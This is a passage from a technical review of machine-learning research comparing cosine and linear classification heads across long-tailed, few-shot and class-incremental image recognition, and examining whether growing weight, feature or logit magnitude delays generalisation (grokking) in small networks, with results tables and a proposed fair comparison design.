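An exponent a of 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, and an exponent of 1 gives them all a length of 1. In the example, the common class's logit becomes 0.45 × 2^(1−a) × |h|, so the rare class has the higher logit once a exceeds 0.17.

They tested this on ImageNet-LT with a ResNeXt-50, alongside three other ways of replacing the head: retraining it while sampling every class equally often, learning one scaling factor per class, and choosing the class with the nearest average feature. The test set had equally many images per class. The table groups the classes by their number of training images.

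| Head | Over 100 images (%) | 20 to 100 (%) | Under 20 (%) | All classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Nearest class average | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
| Retrained linear | 61.8 | 46.2 | 27.4 | 49.6 |
| Rescaled, a = 0.7 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |
| Learned scaling factors | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |
| Cosine | 60.4 | 46.8 | 29.3 | 49.7 |

Rescaling the class vectors quadrupled accuracy on the rarest classes without changing the features or the vectors' directions. The cosine head did about as well, so making the vectors equal in length probably accounts for most of its gain here. The features from ordinary training were good enough, and accuracy fell from 49.5% to 46.3% when Kang and colleagues used balanced sampling to retrain the whole network rather than just the head.

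The exponents chosen on validation data were 0.7 for ImageNet-LT, 0.8 for Places-LT and 0.3 for iNaturalist 2018, all below the value of 1 that fully equalises the class-vector norms. On iNaturalist, an exponent of 0.3 already brought accuracy on all three groups of classes to between 65.3% and 65.9%, and a larger one would have favoured the rare species. A cosine head fixes the exponent at 1, but its features and class vectors can adapt to that during training.

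Equal lengths don't guarantee a better result either. Kobayashi's cosine head at a scale of 60 scored about three points lower than the linear head on ImageNet-LT, and Koromilas and colleagues found that plain NormFace did worse than cross-entropy on long-tailed CIFAR-100.

### When the common class deserves its advantage

A head scores better on a balanced test set if it ignores how common each class was in training. But the classes that were common in training may also be more common in use, and a good classifier should take that into account.

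For the same feature, a cosine head with a scale of 10 gives logits of 4.5 for the common class and 8 for the rare one. If these scores are accurate for equally frequent classes, but the common class is 100 times as frequent, Bayes' rule adds ln 100, or 4.6, to its logit. This raises it to 9.1, so the common class is the better guess. The two classes tie when the common class is 33 times as frequent as the rare one.

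The ImageNet-LT results show that equalising can lower accuracy when common classes also dominate in use. Suppose 90% of the images a system receives come from the classes with over 100 training images, 9% from the middle group and 1% from the rarest, and accuracy within each group stays as in the table. The ordinary head would then classify 62.8% correctly and the rescaled one 57.7%. Equalising removes a bias if the imbalance comes from data collection, but it removes useful information if the same imbalance will hold in use.

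Even then, the length of a class vector is a poor place to store class frequency. A class's frequency should add the same constant to its logit for every image, whereas length multiplies a cosine and a feature length that vary from image to image. A head can instead keep its class vectors equally long and handle frequency separately. Logit adjustment, one of the methods that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) review in *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, does this during training. For an image of class y, its loss is

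ln( 1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(z_k − z_y + t ln(π_k/π_y)) )

where π_k is class k's share of the training images and t sets the strength of the correction. With t = 1, a class 100 times as common as the right one gets a bonus of 4.6 during training, so the right class has to win by more. Leaving the bonus out afterwards gives scores suited to equally common classes, and anyone who knows the frequencies in use can add their logarithms.

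*Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) adapts the pretrained network CLIP with both a cosine head and a class-balanced loss. But *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) argues that gains with CLIP are poor evidence about learning rare classes, because CLIP's 400 million training pairs already included many examples of the classes that are rare in ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist. High accuracy on rare classes in such a network is therefore weak evidence that any particular head helps to learn them.

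### New classes from a few images

Adding a class to a trained network creates a mismatch in length between the old and new class vectors. Gidaris and Komodakis measured its effect on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes with small images. They trained a four-layer network on 64 classes, then added five new classes with five images each, using the average feature of each new class's images as its class vector. The last column below is for a test with equal numbers of images from old and new classes, in which the head chooses among all 69 classes.

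| Head | New classes only (%) | Old classes only (%) | Both together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 64.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 |
| Cosine | 72.8 | 70.7 | 51.9 |
| Inner product, generated vectors | 67.8 | 62.1 | 48.7 |
| Cosine, generated vectors | 74.9 | 70.9 | 60.5 |

The 31.8% in the first row is half of 63.6%, as it would be if the head assigned almost every image of a new class to an old one. The cosine head and the generated vectors both avoided most of these errors. The generated vectors come from a module that mixes the average feature with the vectors of similar old classes. Gidaris and Komodakis trained the module by repeatedly treating some old classes as new, so it could learn suitable vector lengths even for an inner-product head.

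The cosine head also did better when classifying among the new classes alone, where the same procedure produced all five vectors. That gain must come mainly from better features, which Gidaris and Komodakis attribute to more tightly clustered classes.

In a larger ImageNet test with one image per new class, adding a prior over the classes raised the top-5 accuracy of logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, from 40.8% to 52.9%, but lowered the cosine system's from 58.2% to 56.8%. So the cosine scores of old and new classes were apparently already comparable.

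At about the same time, Qi, Brown and Lowe (2017), in *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights*, copied new class vectors directly from features, which they called imprinting. The method has four steps:

1. Train a cosine head on the old classes with one learned scale.
2. Compute the normalised feature of each example of the new class.
3. Average these features.
4. Normalise the average and add it to the head as the new class vector.

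The last step, normalising the average, matters because averaging shortens vectors. If the features of two images of a class typically have a cosine of 0.5, the average of 20 normalised features has a length of about 0.72, while a single one has a length of 1. Without this step, a class with one example would have an advantage over a class with 20, whereas ordinary training favours classes with more examples.

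However, normalising cannot correct a wrong direction. With the same cosine of 0.5, a vector copied from one image is about 45 degrees from the direction of the class's true average. Averaging five images reduces the error to about 24 degrees, and averaging 20 reduces it to about 13.

Qi and colleagues trained a network on 100 bird species, then added 100 more. The table gives accuracy on the new species when the head classifies among all 200.

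| Method | 1 image per species (%) | 5 images (%) | 20 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied vectors, no further training | 21.3 | 39.5 | 49.3 |
| Copied vectors, then fine-tuning | 18.7 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
| Random vectors, then fine-tuning | 5.3 | 35.0 | 65.6 |
| Linear head, all species trained together | 3.9 | 33.0 | 64.9 |

Copying helped most when images were scarcest, and by 20 images fine-tuning had almost closed the gap between the two starting points. Adding species also lowered accuracy on the old ones, from about 75% to 68% when the network learned each new species from one image and half the test images showed old species. *Robust Weight Imprinting* (2025) revisits the method on large pretrained networks, without fine-tuning or a limit on the number of examples.

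Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) questioned how much the cosine head contributes in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*. They trained networks on many classes with a linear or cosine head, froze the features, and fitted a new head of the same kind to five new classes with five images each.

| Network | Birds, linear (%) | Birds, cosine (%) | Mini-ImageNet, linear (%) | Mini-ImageNet, cosine (%) |
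|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 64.2 | 79.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| ResNet-10 | 81.3 | 85.2 | 74.7 | 75.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 82.9 | 83.6 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 73.5 | 76.2 |

In "A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification", the cosine head's 15-point lead over a linear head on bird images shrank to almost nothing as the network got deeper. The paper attributes this to deeper networks already producing tighter classes, which leaves the cosine head less to add. The lead grew with the number of candidate classes. With ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet, it was 1.4 points with five classes and 8.8 points with 20.

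When a network was trained on Mini-ImageNet and the new classes were birds, the linear head reached 65.6% accuracy and the cosine head 62.0%. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that clustering each class more tightly makes the features harder to adapt, which agrees with the transfer results of Kornblith and colleagues.

Equal class-vector lengths are unlikely to explain the gains in these experiments. Every new class had the same number of examples, so there was little length bias to remove. The cosine head also multiplied each class's cosine by a separate learned number, which can favour a class just as a longer vector can.

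Training details can matter more than the choice of head. *Meta-Baseline* (2020) changed the settings of one of its Mini-ImageNet baselines one after another, and replacing Adam with plain gradient descent at a larger batch size and learning rate raised one-image accuracy from 53.6% to 59.2%. In the original comparison, the two heads differed by 0.1 points on that test with ResNet-18. *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Video Classification* (2021) also found that a cosine head was not necessarily better than a linear one, especially with pretrained weights. Feng and Watanabe's few-example results, in which keeping the image's feature length usually beat cosine, are consistent with this.

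### Classes learned in sequence

In class-incremental learning, a network learns groups of classes one after another and must still recognise all of them, with few or no stored images of the old ones. Each new group therefore dominates its round of training. In *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*, Hou, Pan and colleagues (2019) found that the vectors and biases of new classes became much larger than those of old classes, which biased predictions towards the new ones. This imbalance reflects only the order of training, not how common the classes are in use, so there is a clear case for giving all class vectors equal length.

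They introduced a cosine head with a learned scale and no biases, but they also had to limit changes in the directions of features and old class vectors. Keeping the angles between the two the same is not enough, because both could rotate together. They therefore froze the old class vectors and added a loss of 1 minus the cosine between an image's features in the old and new networks. Another loss pushed the features of stored images from old classes away from the most similar new class vectors.

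When the remaining classes arrived in ten rounds, the complete method reduced errors by more than 6% on CIFAR-100 and 13% on ImageNet. That gain comes from all three changes together, so it doesn't measure the effect of the cosine head alone.

With large pretrained networks, the head often needs no gradient training. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the usual method as assigning each image to the class whose average feature has the highest cosine similarity to the image's feature. *CASP* (2026) applies the same idea to new classes with few examples, and points out that the old class vectors stay fixed when new ones are added. This prevents forgetting in the vectors, but the classifier can still assign images from an old class to a new one, as in the bird experiment.

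The remaining difficulties concern direction. *Unlocking Prototype Potential* (2026) argues that averages from few images are unreliable and that their errors accumulate from one task to the next, so it learns corrections for each class and task. *Semantic-Guided Dynamic Sparsification for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) trains a separate small add-on module for each task, so averages from different tasks are not directly comparable. It stores the mean and covariance of each old class's features, samples artificial features from them and uses these to realign the old class vectors.

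A cosine head can still be biased towards new classes when all its class vectors have the same length. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) analyses training in which synthetic images replace the missing images of old classes. Let v_s be the direction that separates new classes from old, and v_d the direction that separates real images from synthetic ones. Real images of new classes then lie at v_s + v_d and synthetic images of old classes at −v_s − v_d, and the class vectors end up pointing in those two directions. A real image of an old class lies at v_d − v_s. Its inner product with the new class's direction is |v_d|² − |v_s|², and its inner product with the old class's direction is the negative of that, so the head classifies the image as new when v_d is longer than v_s.

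If v_d is twice as long as v_s and at right angles to it, the cosines are 0.6 for the new class and −0.6 for the old one. The head is wrong by a wide margin because it has learned to distinguish real images from synthetic ones, and rescaling the vectors cannot change that.

### Unequal accuracy with equal class sizes

Even when every class has the same number of images, accuracy can vary widely between classes. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies every image correctly in its best class and 16% in its worst, although its class vectors are already about equally long. The features of the hard classes are more widely scattered.

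They proved an upper bound on the error rate that takes this into account. Apart from the training loss and a small remainder, it contains the term

(4√2 Λ K / √N) × √( Σ_k r_k² / γ_k² )

Here N is the number of training images, Λ is the maximum length of a class vector, r_k² is the average squared feature length in class k, and γ_k is the target training margin for that class. r_k² equals the squared length of the class's average feature plus the average squared distance of its features from that average, so scatter raises the bound. If the average margin is fixed, the sum is smallest when γ_k is proportional to r_k^(2/3). A class with eight times the average squared length of another should therefore get twice the margin.

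The bound is far too loose to predict error rates. For CIFAR-100, with equal margins and feature lengths, the term is about 25Λr/γ. The gap between logits cannot exceed about 2Λr, so the term is above 12 at any margin the head could reach, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is useful as a guide to how margins should differ between classes.

Their loss divides all the logits for an image of class y by γ_y, which gives each class its own temperature. A second penalty discourages large distances between features of the same class. The table shows accuracy before and after adding both, with each dataset's classes split into thirds by accuracy.

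| Network and data | All classes (%) | Easiest third (%) | Hardest third (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 70.9 → 73.9 | 84.5 → 85.9 | 56.7 → 61.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.5 → 89.9 | 52.6 → 55.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 75.6 → 77.1 | 91.4 → 91.7 | 57.0 → 59.8 |

On CIFAR-100, the class-specific margins alone reached 72.8% accuracy, while a single tuned margin shared by all classes reached 70.6%, slightly below ordinary training. Margins based on class frequency also made little difference, as expected, since the classes are equally frequent.

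CLIP uses a cosine head, so every normalised feature has length 1, r_k is the same for all classes, and the formula gives them equal margins. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring features with the L3 norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute entries. For a vector of length 1, this norm is large when a few entries dominate and small when the entries are similar in size. It does not directly measure how widely a class's images scatter, so the CLIP gains may come more from the second penalty than from the margins.

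## Whether growing magnitude delays generalisation

Power and colleagues first described delayed generalisation, or grokking, in small networks in 2022. The usual test problem is modular addition, in which the network adds two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and gives the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. Each possible answer is a class, so there are 113 classes. There are 12,769 possible input pairs. The network trains on a random share of them, often 30% or 40%, and the rest form the test set.

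The delay can be long. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) trained a small network on addition modulo 59. Its accuracy passed 99% on the training questions after 175 steps, but took 3,675 steps to reach 90% on questions it had not been trained on.

During the delay, the network has already memorised its training questions. Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 that the solution it eventually finds places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds their angles. With 113 numbers, 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. Their sum is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. The network uses several such circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order.

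Growing magnitude could plausibly delay generalisation because a network that has memorised its training set can keep lowering its loss through length alone, while the directions improve slowly, as they do on separable data. Magnitude can mean the length of the weights, the hidden features or the logits, and these usually grow together. In a bias-free ReLU network with three layers of weights, for example, making every weight 15% larger makes the logits 52% larger, because 1.15³ is 1.52. To find out which of the three matters, an experiment has to change one while holding the others fixed.

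### Updates that only scale the logits

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, defined the suspect kind of training step precisely. Let f(θ; x) be the logits that a network with weights θ gives for input x. An update d is naive loss minimisation if it lowers the training loss and, for some number c greater than 1,

f(θ + d; x) = c f(θ; x) for every input x

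Such an update cannot change any answer. In a bias-free network with L layers, a small multiple of the weights themselves has this effect, because

f((1 + a)θ; x) = (1 + a)^L f(θ; x)

This direction is always available once the network classifies every training example correctly. Most networks with biases also have a version of it, because scaling up the last layer is enough.

Prieto and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and a network with two hidden layers on arithmetic modulo 113, without weight decay. After training accuracy reached 100%, the updates turned towards the scaling direction. In the output layers, the cosine between the update and that direction rose as high as 0.9, at which point 81% of the update's squared length goes into scaling.

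To test whether the scaling causes the delay, they removed it. Their method, ⊥Grad, takes the gradient g and subtracts the part that lies along the weights:

g − [(θ · g)/(θ · θ)] θ

A transformer trained this way on modular subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay and without a memorisation phase. On addition, the method also generalised sooner than weight decay did at the best of several strengths. The method does not keep the weights short. A plain gradient step at right angles to the weights can only lengthen them, for the same reason that a cosine loss lengthens features.

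This also suggests why weight decay usually ends the delay, but only after a while. Naive loss minimisation lengthens the weights, and weight decay pulls them back along the same line. Early on, longer weights lower the cross-entropy by more than they raise the penalty, so training keeps lengthening them. The remaining updates have to improve the directions only once the two effects balance.

Delayed generalisation also requires memorising to be easy. Most experiments give each number its own input entry, which makes the questions easy to tell apart. When Prieto and colleagues replaced these inputs with random 14-digit binary codes and kept the arithmetic and the loss the same, training and test accuracy rose together without any regularisation. So growing magnitude prolongs the memorisation phase where there is one, but something else has to let the network memorise first.

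### When rounding stops training

With small training sets and no weight decay, networks often never generalise. Prieto and colleagues traced this to rounding. The usual 32-bit number format keeps 24 binary digits, so adding a very small number to a large one leaves the large one unchanged. Softmax adds up one exponential per class. If the correct class's logit exceeds another class's by more than about 17, the other class's exponential is too small to change the total. When this holds for every wrong class, the computed probability is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. The correct class's logit then gets no gradient, a state that Prieto and colleagues call softmax collapse.

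They found that with somewhat larger training sets, test accuracy started to rise without weight decay, then stopped rising when collapse set in. Collapse came later with 64-bit numbers, whose threshold is a lead of about 37, and earlier with 16-bit numbers. In another run, they set the correct class's gradients to zero at epoch 6,000 in a network that was generalising, and its progress stopped in much the same way.

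Their remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. It maps a logit x to x + 1 if x is zero or more, and to 1/(1 − x) if x is negative. For logits of 17 and 0, softmax favours the first class by 24 million to 1 and StableMax by 18 to 1. With StableMax, networks generalised on three standard tasks without regularisation, in settings where ordinary softmax left them at chance. The networks' weights grew substantially as they generalised, so generalisation does not require the weight norm to shrink.

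The delay remained, however. Rounding explains why some networks never generalise. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay in those that do to the scaling of the logits. Dividing the logits by 100,000 only postponed collapse, since the network could keep enlarging them. Adding the length of the logit vector to the loss did lead to generalisation.

### Holding the weights at a fixed length

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, first trained networks with weight decay, without constraining the weights' length. The weights grew during memorisation and then shrank, and for a given modulus and weight decay the network generalised at almost the same weight length every time. They then trained new networks and, after every step, rescaled all the weights to a chosen multiple of that length. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy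 for a modulus of 59.

| Held length, relative to free training | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at every length, so no single length is necessary. But the delay grew roughly exponentially with length, about doubling for every 10% increase. The constraint also has to last to change the delay much, since rescaling the weights once and then leaving them free changed it by a factor of at most 1.2. Similarly, Rupa's features returned to their old length after a single rescaling.

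Rescaling the weights also rescales the logits, so this experiment cannot show which of them matters. In a follow-up, Truong separated the two by keeping the weight norm fixed and dividing the logits by a constant temperature before computing the loss. Logit length in the table is the average length of the vector of 59 logits after this division, measured when the network generalised.

| Weight length | Temperature | Logit length | Steps to 90% test accuracy |
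|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 15% longer | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 15% longer | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 15% longer | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 15% longer | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Lengthening the weights by 15% multiplied the delay by 3.4. Raising the temperature removed most of the added delay, although the weights stayed just as long. Truong read off a delay of about 5,170 steps for the longer-weight networks at the usual logit length of 23.9. That removes 83% of the extra delay, or 7,430 of 8,925 steps. With a modulus of 97, the figure was 89%.

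Weight length still seems to have a modest effect of its own. At equal logit length, the networks with longer weights took about 1.4 times as long to generalise as the usual networks when the modulus was 59, and about 1.3 times as long when it was 97.

Two checks strengthen the result. At a modulus of 59, memorisation took 175 to 200 steps at every temperature tested, so changing the temperature didn't simply speed up all of training. Truong also branched several runs from one saved network. With the weights held at their saved length, the delay was 7,200 steps, and with them held 15% longer, it was 24,162. Both runs rescaled the weights at every step, so the rescaling itself cannot explain the difference.

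The likely mechanism is the one that slows cosine heads at large scales, where the gradient almost vanishes once the training examples are right.

Under squared error, which does not keep falling as logits grow, longer weights still lengthened the delay, by factors of 1.9 and 1.7 at the two moduli, but changing the temperature changed logit length by only about 10%. Weight length must therefore affect the delay partly through something other than logit length, which Truong does not identify.

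At the largest lengths, rounding errors apparently brought generalisation forward. Truong repeated two runs with 64-bit numbers. At 15% extra length, the 64-bit and 32-bit networks generalised at about the same time. At 25%, the 32-bit network generalised after about 25,400 steps, with 31% of its training examples in softmax collapse, while the 64-bit network had not generalised after 60,000. Prieto and colleagues saw the opposite effect of rounding errors without weight decay. Rounding may also explain why the delay in the first table grows more slowly between 1.15 and 1.30, if those runs used 32-bit numbers as well.

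### Normalising the vectors inside a transformer

A transformer carries one vector for each input symbol through its layers, and each layer adds its output to that running total, which researchers call the residual stream. LayerNorm, where a network has it, usually standardises what goes into a layer and leaves the total itself free to grow. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) removed this freedom from a one-layer transformer with three changes:

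1. Divide the residual vector by its length before each layer and again after each addition.
2. Divide each output vector, the equivalent of a class vector, by its length.
3. Multiply the resulting cosines by a fixed number, 10.

When applied to a normalised feature, the last two steps make the output layer a cosine head with a scale of 10. With 113 equally spread classes, this head can give the correct class a probability of at most 99.5%, so the network can no longer keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits.

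Yildirim trained ten networks of each kind on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the questions. The table shows the average epoch at which they generalised.

| Network | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, weight decay | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Fully normalised, weight decay | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Fully normalised, no weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |

Without weight decay, the normalised network generalised 22 times as fast as the ordinary one at the lower learning rate and nearly 10 times as fast at the higher one. The normalised network's training and test accuracy rose together. Raising the learning rate sixfold shortened the ordinary network's delay by a factor of seven, so part of its long delay in the first column is due to slow training.

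Weight decay caused problems in the normalised network at the higher learning rate. Yildirim argues that shrinking the weights has little effect on this network's outputs but makes each update change the weights' direction more, which can destabilise training. Cosine heads have the same problem when their vectors become very short.

Feature magnitude is only part of the explanation for the delay. Yildirim forced the LayerNorm transformer's attention, the mechanism that decides how much each symbol contributes, to weight all three input symbols equally. That network also generalised without a delay, though its feature lengths were no more constrained than before. Equal weights suit addition because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. These runs also changed one optimiser setting, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.

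The second result comes from a different task, combining permutations of five objects. Order matters in this task, unlike in modular addition. The ordinary transformer generalised in eight of ten runs, after about 40,000 epochs on average. In all ten runs, the normalised one fitted the training set perfectly but failed to generalise within 100,000 epochs, so fixing the lengths prevented generalisation here instead of speeding it up. The circular solution for modular addition needs only angles, which a sphere provides. Yildirim argues that networks solve the permutation task with a different kind of structure, which a rigid sphere obstructs.

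### Penalising hidden length

Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, used a penalty where Yildirim used a hard constraint. For a hidden feature h with d entries, they added

λ (|h| − √d)² / d

to the cross-entropy loss, with λ set to 0.05. The target length √d corresponds to entries with an average square of 1. In a layer of 512 units it is about 22.6, and a feature of length 100 would cost 0.58.

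Tiwari and colleagues split the gradient with respect to h into a radial part, which lies along h and changes its length, and an angular part, which is at right angles to h and changes its direction. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the radial part would account for 1/d of its squared length. With the penalty, the radial share was about 0.15/d from the start of training. They interpret this as the penalty redirecting training towards angular updates.

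That reading is a little too strong, because this penalty can speed up turning only indirectly. Like other penalties on feature length, it has a gradient that lies entirely along h, so for any given feature it only cancels the outward push of the cross-entropy and leaves the angular part of the gradient unchanged. By keeping features short, it can keep the loss from vanishing and let a step of a given size turn them further.

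The gains were large in a plain network and smaller in transformers. Generalisation means passing 90% test accuracy. The addition tasks in the first two rows are modulo 97.

| Network and task | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, modular addition | 15,540 epochs | 2,460 epochs | 6.3 |
| Transformer, modular addition | 8,000 epochs | 5,200 epochs | 1.5 |
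| nanoGPT, three-digit addition | 22,500 steps | 9,800 steps | 2.3 |

The comparison in the first row is with strong weight decay. With weak weight decay, the two-layer network did not generalise within 100,000 epochs. nanoGPT is a small language model, and this version has about 10 million weights.

LayerNorm probably explains much of the smaller gain in transformers, because it already removes a good deal of the variation in length. A transformer with neither LayerNorm nor the penalty failed to generalise within 100,000 epochs. With the penalty alone it generalised after 14,500 epochs, and with LayerNorm alone after 8,000.

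The size of the gain in the plain network is uncertain. One comparison puts the penalised network's onset at 6,167 epochs instead of 2,460, for what appears to be the same set-up, which would make the speed-up 2.5-fold. Tiwari and colleagues' statement that LayerNorm achieves 80% of the penalty's acceleration is correct only with the slower figure. A sweep over training-set size fits the faster figure better, with onsets of 1,320 epochs at 60% of the questions and 6,680 at 40%. The penalty helped under either figure, and at every training-set size they tried.

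Raising the penalty weight λ from 0.001 to 0.05 brought the onset of generalisation forward from 8,200 epochs to 2,460, but raising it to 1 delayed onset to 9,900. Tiwari and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational because the penalty simultaneously shortened features, kept them spread over more directions and flattened the loss.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) test the effect of hidden length more directly in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*. At each step of training a transformer without LayerNorm, they measured how much the training loss would rise if they normalised the input to its fully connected layers, but they did not train on this measurement. Normalising raised the loss sharply while the network was memorising and much less once it generalised. The memorised answers therefore depended on feature length far more than the general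 solution did.

They then built transformers with LayerNorm in different places. Putting it only on the input to the fully connected layers gave the fastest generalisation. Putting it only on the vectors that set the attention weights was harmful, and that network did not generalise within 10,000 epochs. Length seems to be a shortcut in one part of the transformer and useful in another, which may be why hard constraints on the whole network have mixed results.

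### Whether the output layer alone is enough

Yildirim found that limiting the output layer did not remove the delay, although it should have if, as Truong argues, large logits cause it. A LayerNorm transformer with normalised output vectors still memorised first and generalised late. In the multiplication experiments, every network had normalised output vectors and a fixed scale, but the LayerNorm network took 28,220 epochs to reach 95% test accuracy, compared with 2,200 for the fully normalised one.

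The delay that remains when only the class vectors are normalised doesn't contradict Truong, because training can still enlarge the logits by lengthening the features. Yildirim explains the delay the same way. The fully normalised network fixes the hidden lengths and also keeps every logit between −10 and 10, so it should generalise early whether the delay depends on hidden lengths, as Yildirim argues, or on logits, as Truong does.

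A simple experiment could separate these explanations by normalising the last feature and the output vectors, fixing the scale, and leaving the rest of the residual stream alone. If the delay disappeared, the logits would be enough to explain it. If most of the delay remained, hidden length would matter for some other reason, perhaps the shortcut that Singh and colleagues found. Yildirim used only one scale, so it is also unknown whether a fully normalised network with a scale of 50 or 100 would generalise late, as it should if scale matters most.

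Some evidence suggests that the logit account will not apply unchanged to transformers. Truong repeated the temperature test on a transformer without LayerNorm. Lengthening the weights by 15% raised the delay from 1,238 steps to 16,112, while the logit length measured at generalisation fell from 208 to 165. Raising the temperature to 1.7 shortened the delay to 3,462 steps, with a logit length of 177. Temperature clearly controls the delay in this network, but the measured logit length does not track it. Truong considers this measurement noisy because the transformer's logits grow erratically.

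The simpler network also provides a counterexample. Truong kept the total weight length fixed and moved some of it from the first layer to the last. At a modulus of 59, this cut the delay from 3,962 steps to 1,825, although the logit length hardly changed, from 24.5 to 24.8. Only 9 of the 12 runs generalised in that setting, so this is weaker evidence than the temperature test. But it means that two networks with almost equally long logits can have very different delays.

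Singh and colleagues found the opposite effect. When they multiplied a transformer's outputs by a constant and kept the learning rate the same, larger constants led to faster generalisation. Dividing the logits by a smaller temperature is the same operation, but it slowed generalisation in Truong's experiments. The results probably differ because Truong held the weights at a fixed length and Singh and colleagues did not. When the length can change, a larger multiplier lets the network reach the same logits with shorter weights, which change direction faster. The multiplier is then a poor guide to how large the logits become.

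Limiting the logits does not guarantee an early solution either. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, studied a linear two-class classifier whose loss for an example with signed logit z is

(1 − α) ln(1 + e^(−z)) + α z²

The second term gives the loss a minimum at a finite logit, about 1.1 when α is 0.1 and about 4.7 when α is 0.001. In a simplified problem with one useful direction and many noisy ones, a weak penalty of this kind itself produced delayed generalisation when there were between one and two training examples per input dimension. Presumably the network first fits the noise, as it would without the penalty, and the weak penalty then slowly corrects the direction.

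### What a test on natural data would need

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks with one or two layers learning arithmetic. Truong's estimates of 83% and 89% come from one architecture at two moduli. Unlike tasks with photographs or text, these arithmetic tasks have an exact rule, few possible inputs and a sharp change from chance to perfect accuracy.

The few trials on natural data show little benefit. Prieto and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images and the language model GPT-2 Small on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives test or validation accuracy, counting a WikiText prediction as correct if the next token is among the model's top five guesses.

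| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet (%) | WikiText (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 87.2 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| StableMax | 87.0 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 51.9 |
| ⊥Grad | 87.2 | 62.7 | 69.0 | 59.6 |

Only ⊥Grad's gain of 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 stands out. A method that shortens the delay before generalisation can't be expected to help where there is no delay. The language model saw its training text once, so it could not memorise first and generalise later, and the ordinary networks already used weight decay. Tiwari and colleagues likewise found that their penalty slightly worsened a small model trained on Shakespeare's text.

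Generalisation can be delayed on natural data, but often because researchers set up the conditions for it. Prieto and colleagues reproduced a delay on MNIST by training on 200 images with the starting weights scaled up a hundredfold. Almost every example was in softmax collapse from the start, and the network recovered only with weight decay. This shows that excessive magnitude can cause a delay on images, but not that ordinary training produces enough magnitude to cause one. Truong and colleagues cite Golechha, who found delayed generalisation on MNIST and film reviews without weight decay, while the weights grew.

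A useful test would need a natural dataset on which a network with ordinary starting weights fits its training set well before its test accuracy stops improving. It would control the length of the weights, the length of the hidden features and the scale of the logits separately, holding each one fixed throughout training because the effect of a single rescaling fades. Each version would need to be run at several learning rates, since changing a vector's length also changes how fast it turns. Repeating the runs with 64-bit numbers would show whether rounding affected the results.

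Measuring only the time to reach a chosen test accuracy would not be enough to show whether growing magnitude delays generalisation. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which leftover noise can keep accuracy below the threshold long after the weight on the useful feature is nearly right. The delay also depends on the starting weights, the strength of the signal and the number of examples per input dimension, so similar accuracy curves can have different causes. A test on photographs would have to track the angles between features and class vectors on new images throughout training. If magnitude is responsible, those angles should change little during the delay and start improving sooner when the logits cannot grow.

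## How to compare a cosine head with a linear head fairly

Unlike a linear head, a cosine head normalises both the features and the class vectors. To separate the effects of these two changes, a comparison needs four versions of the head: one that normalises neither, one that normalises only the features, one that normalises only the class vectors, and one that normalises both. Feng and Watanabe used the same design for text search. All four versions should share the same backbone, training images and schedule, and each should get the same number of tuning runs.

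| Arm | What to tune, besides the learning rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | Weight decay on the last layer, and a fixed number that multiplies the logits |
| Features only | The feature radius, and weight decay on the class vectors |
| Class vectors only | Weight decay or a feature penalty, and a fixed number that multiplies the logits |
| Both | The scale |

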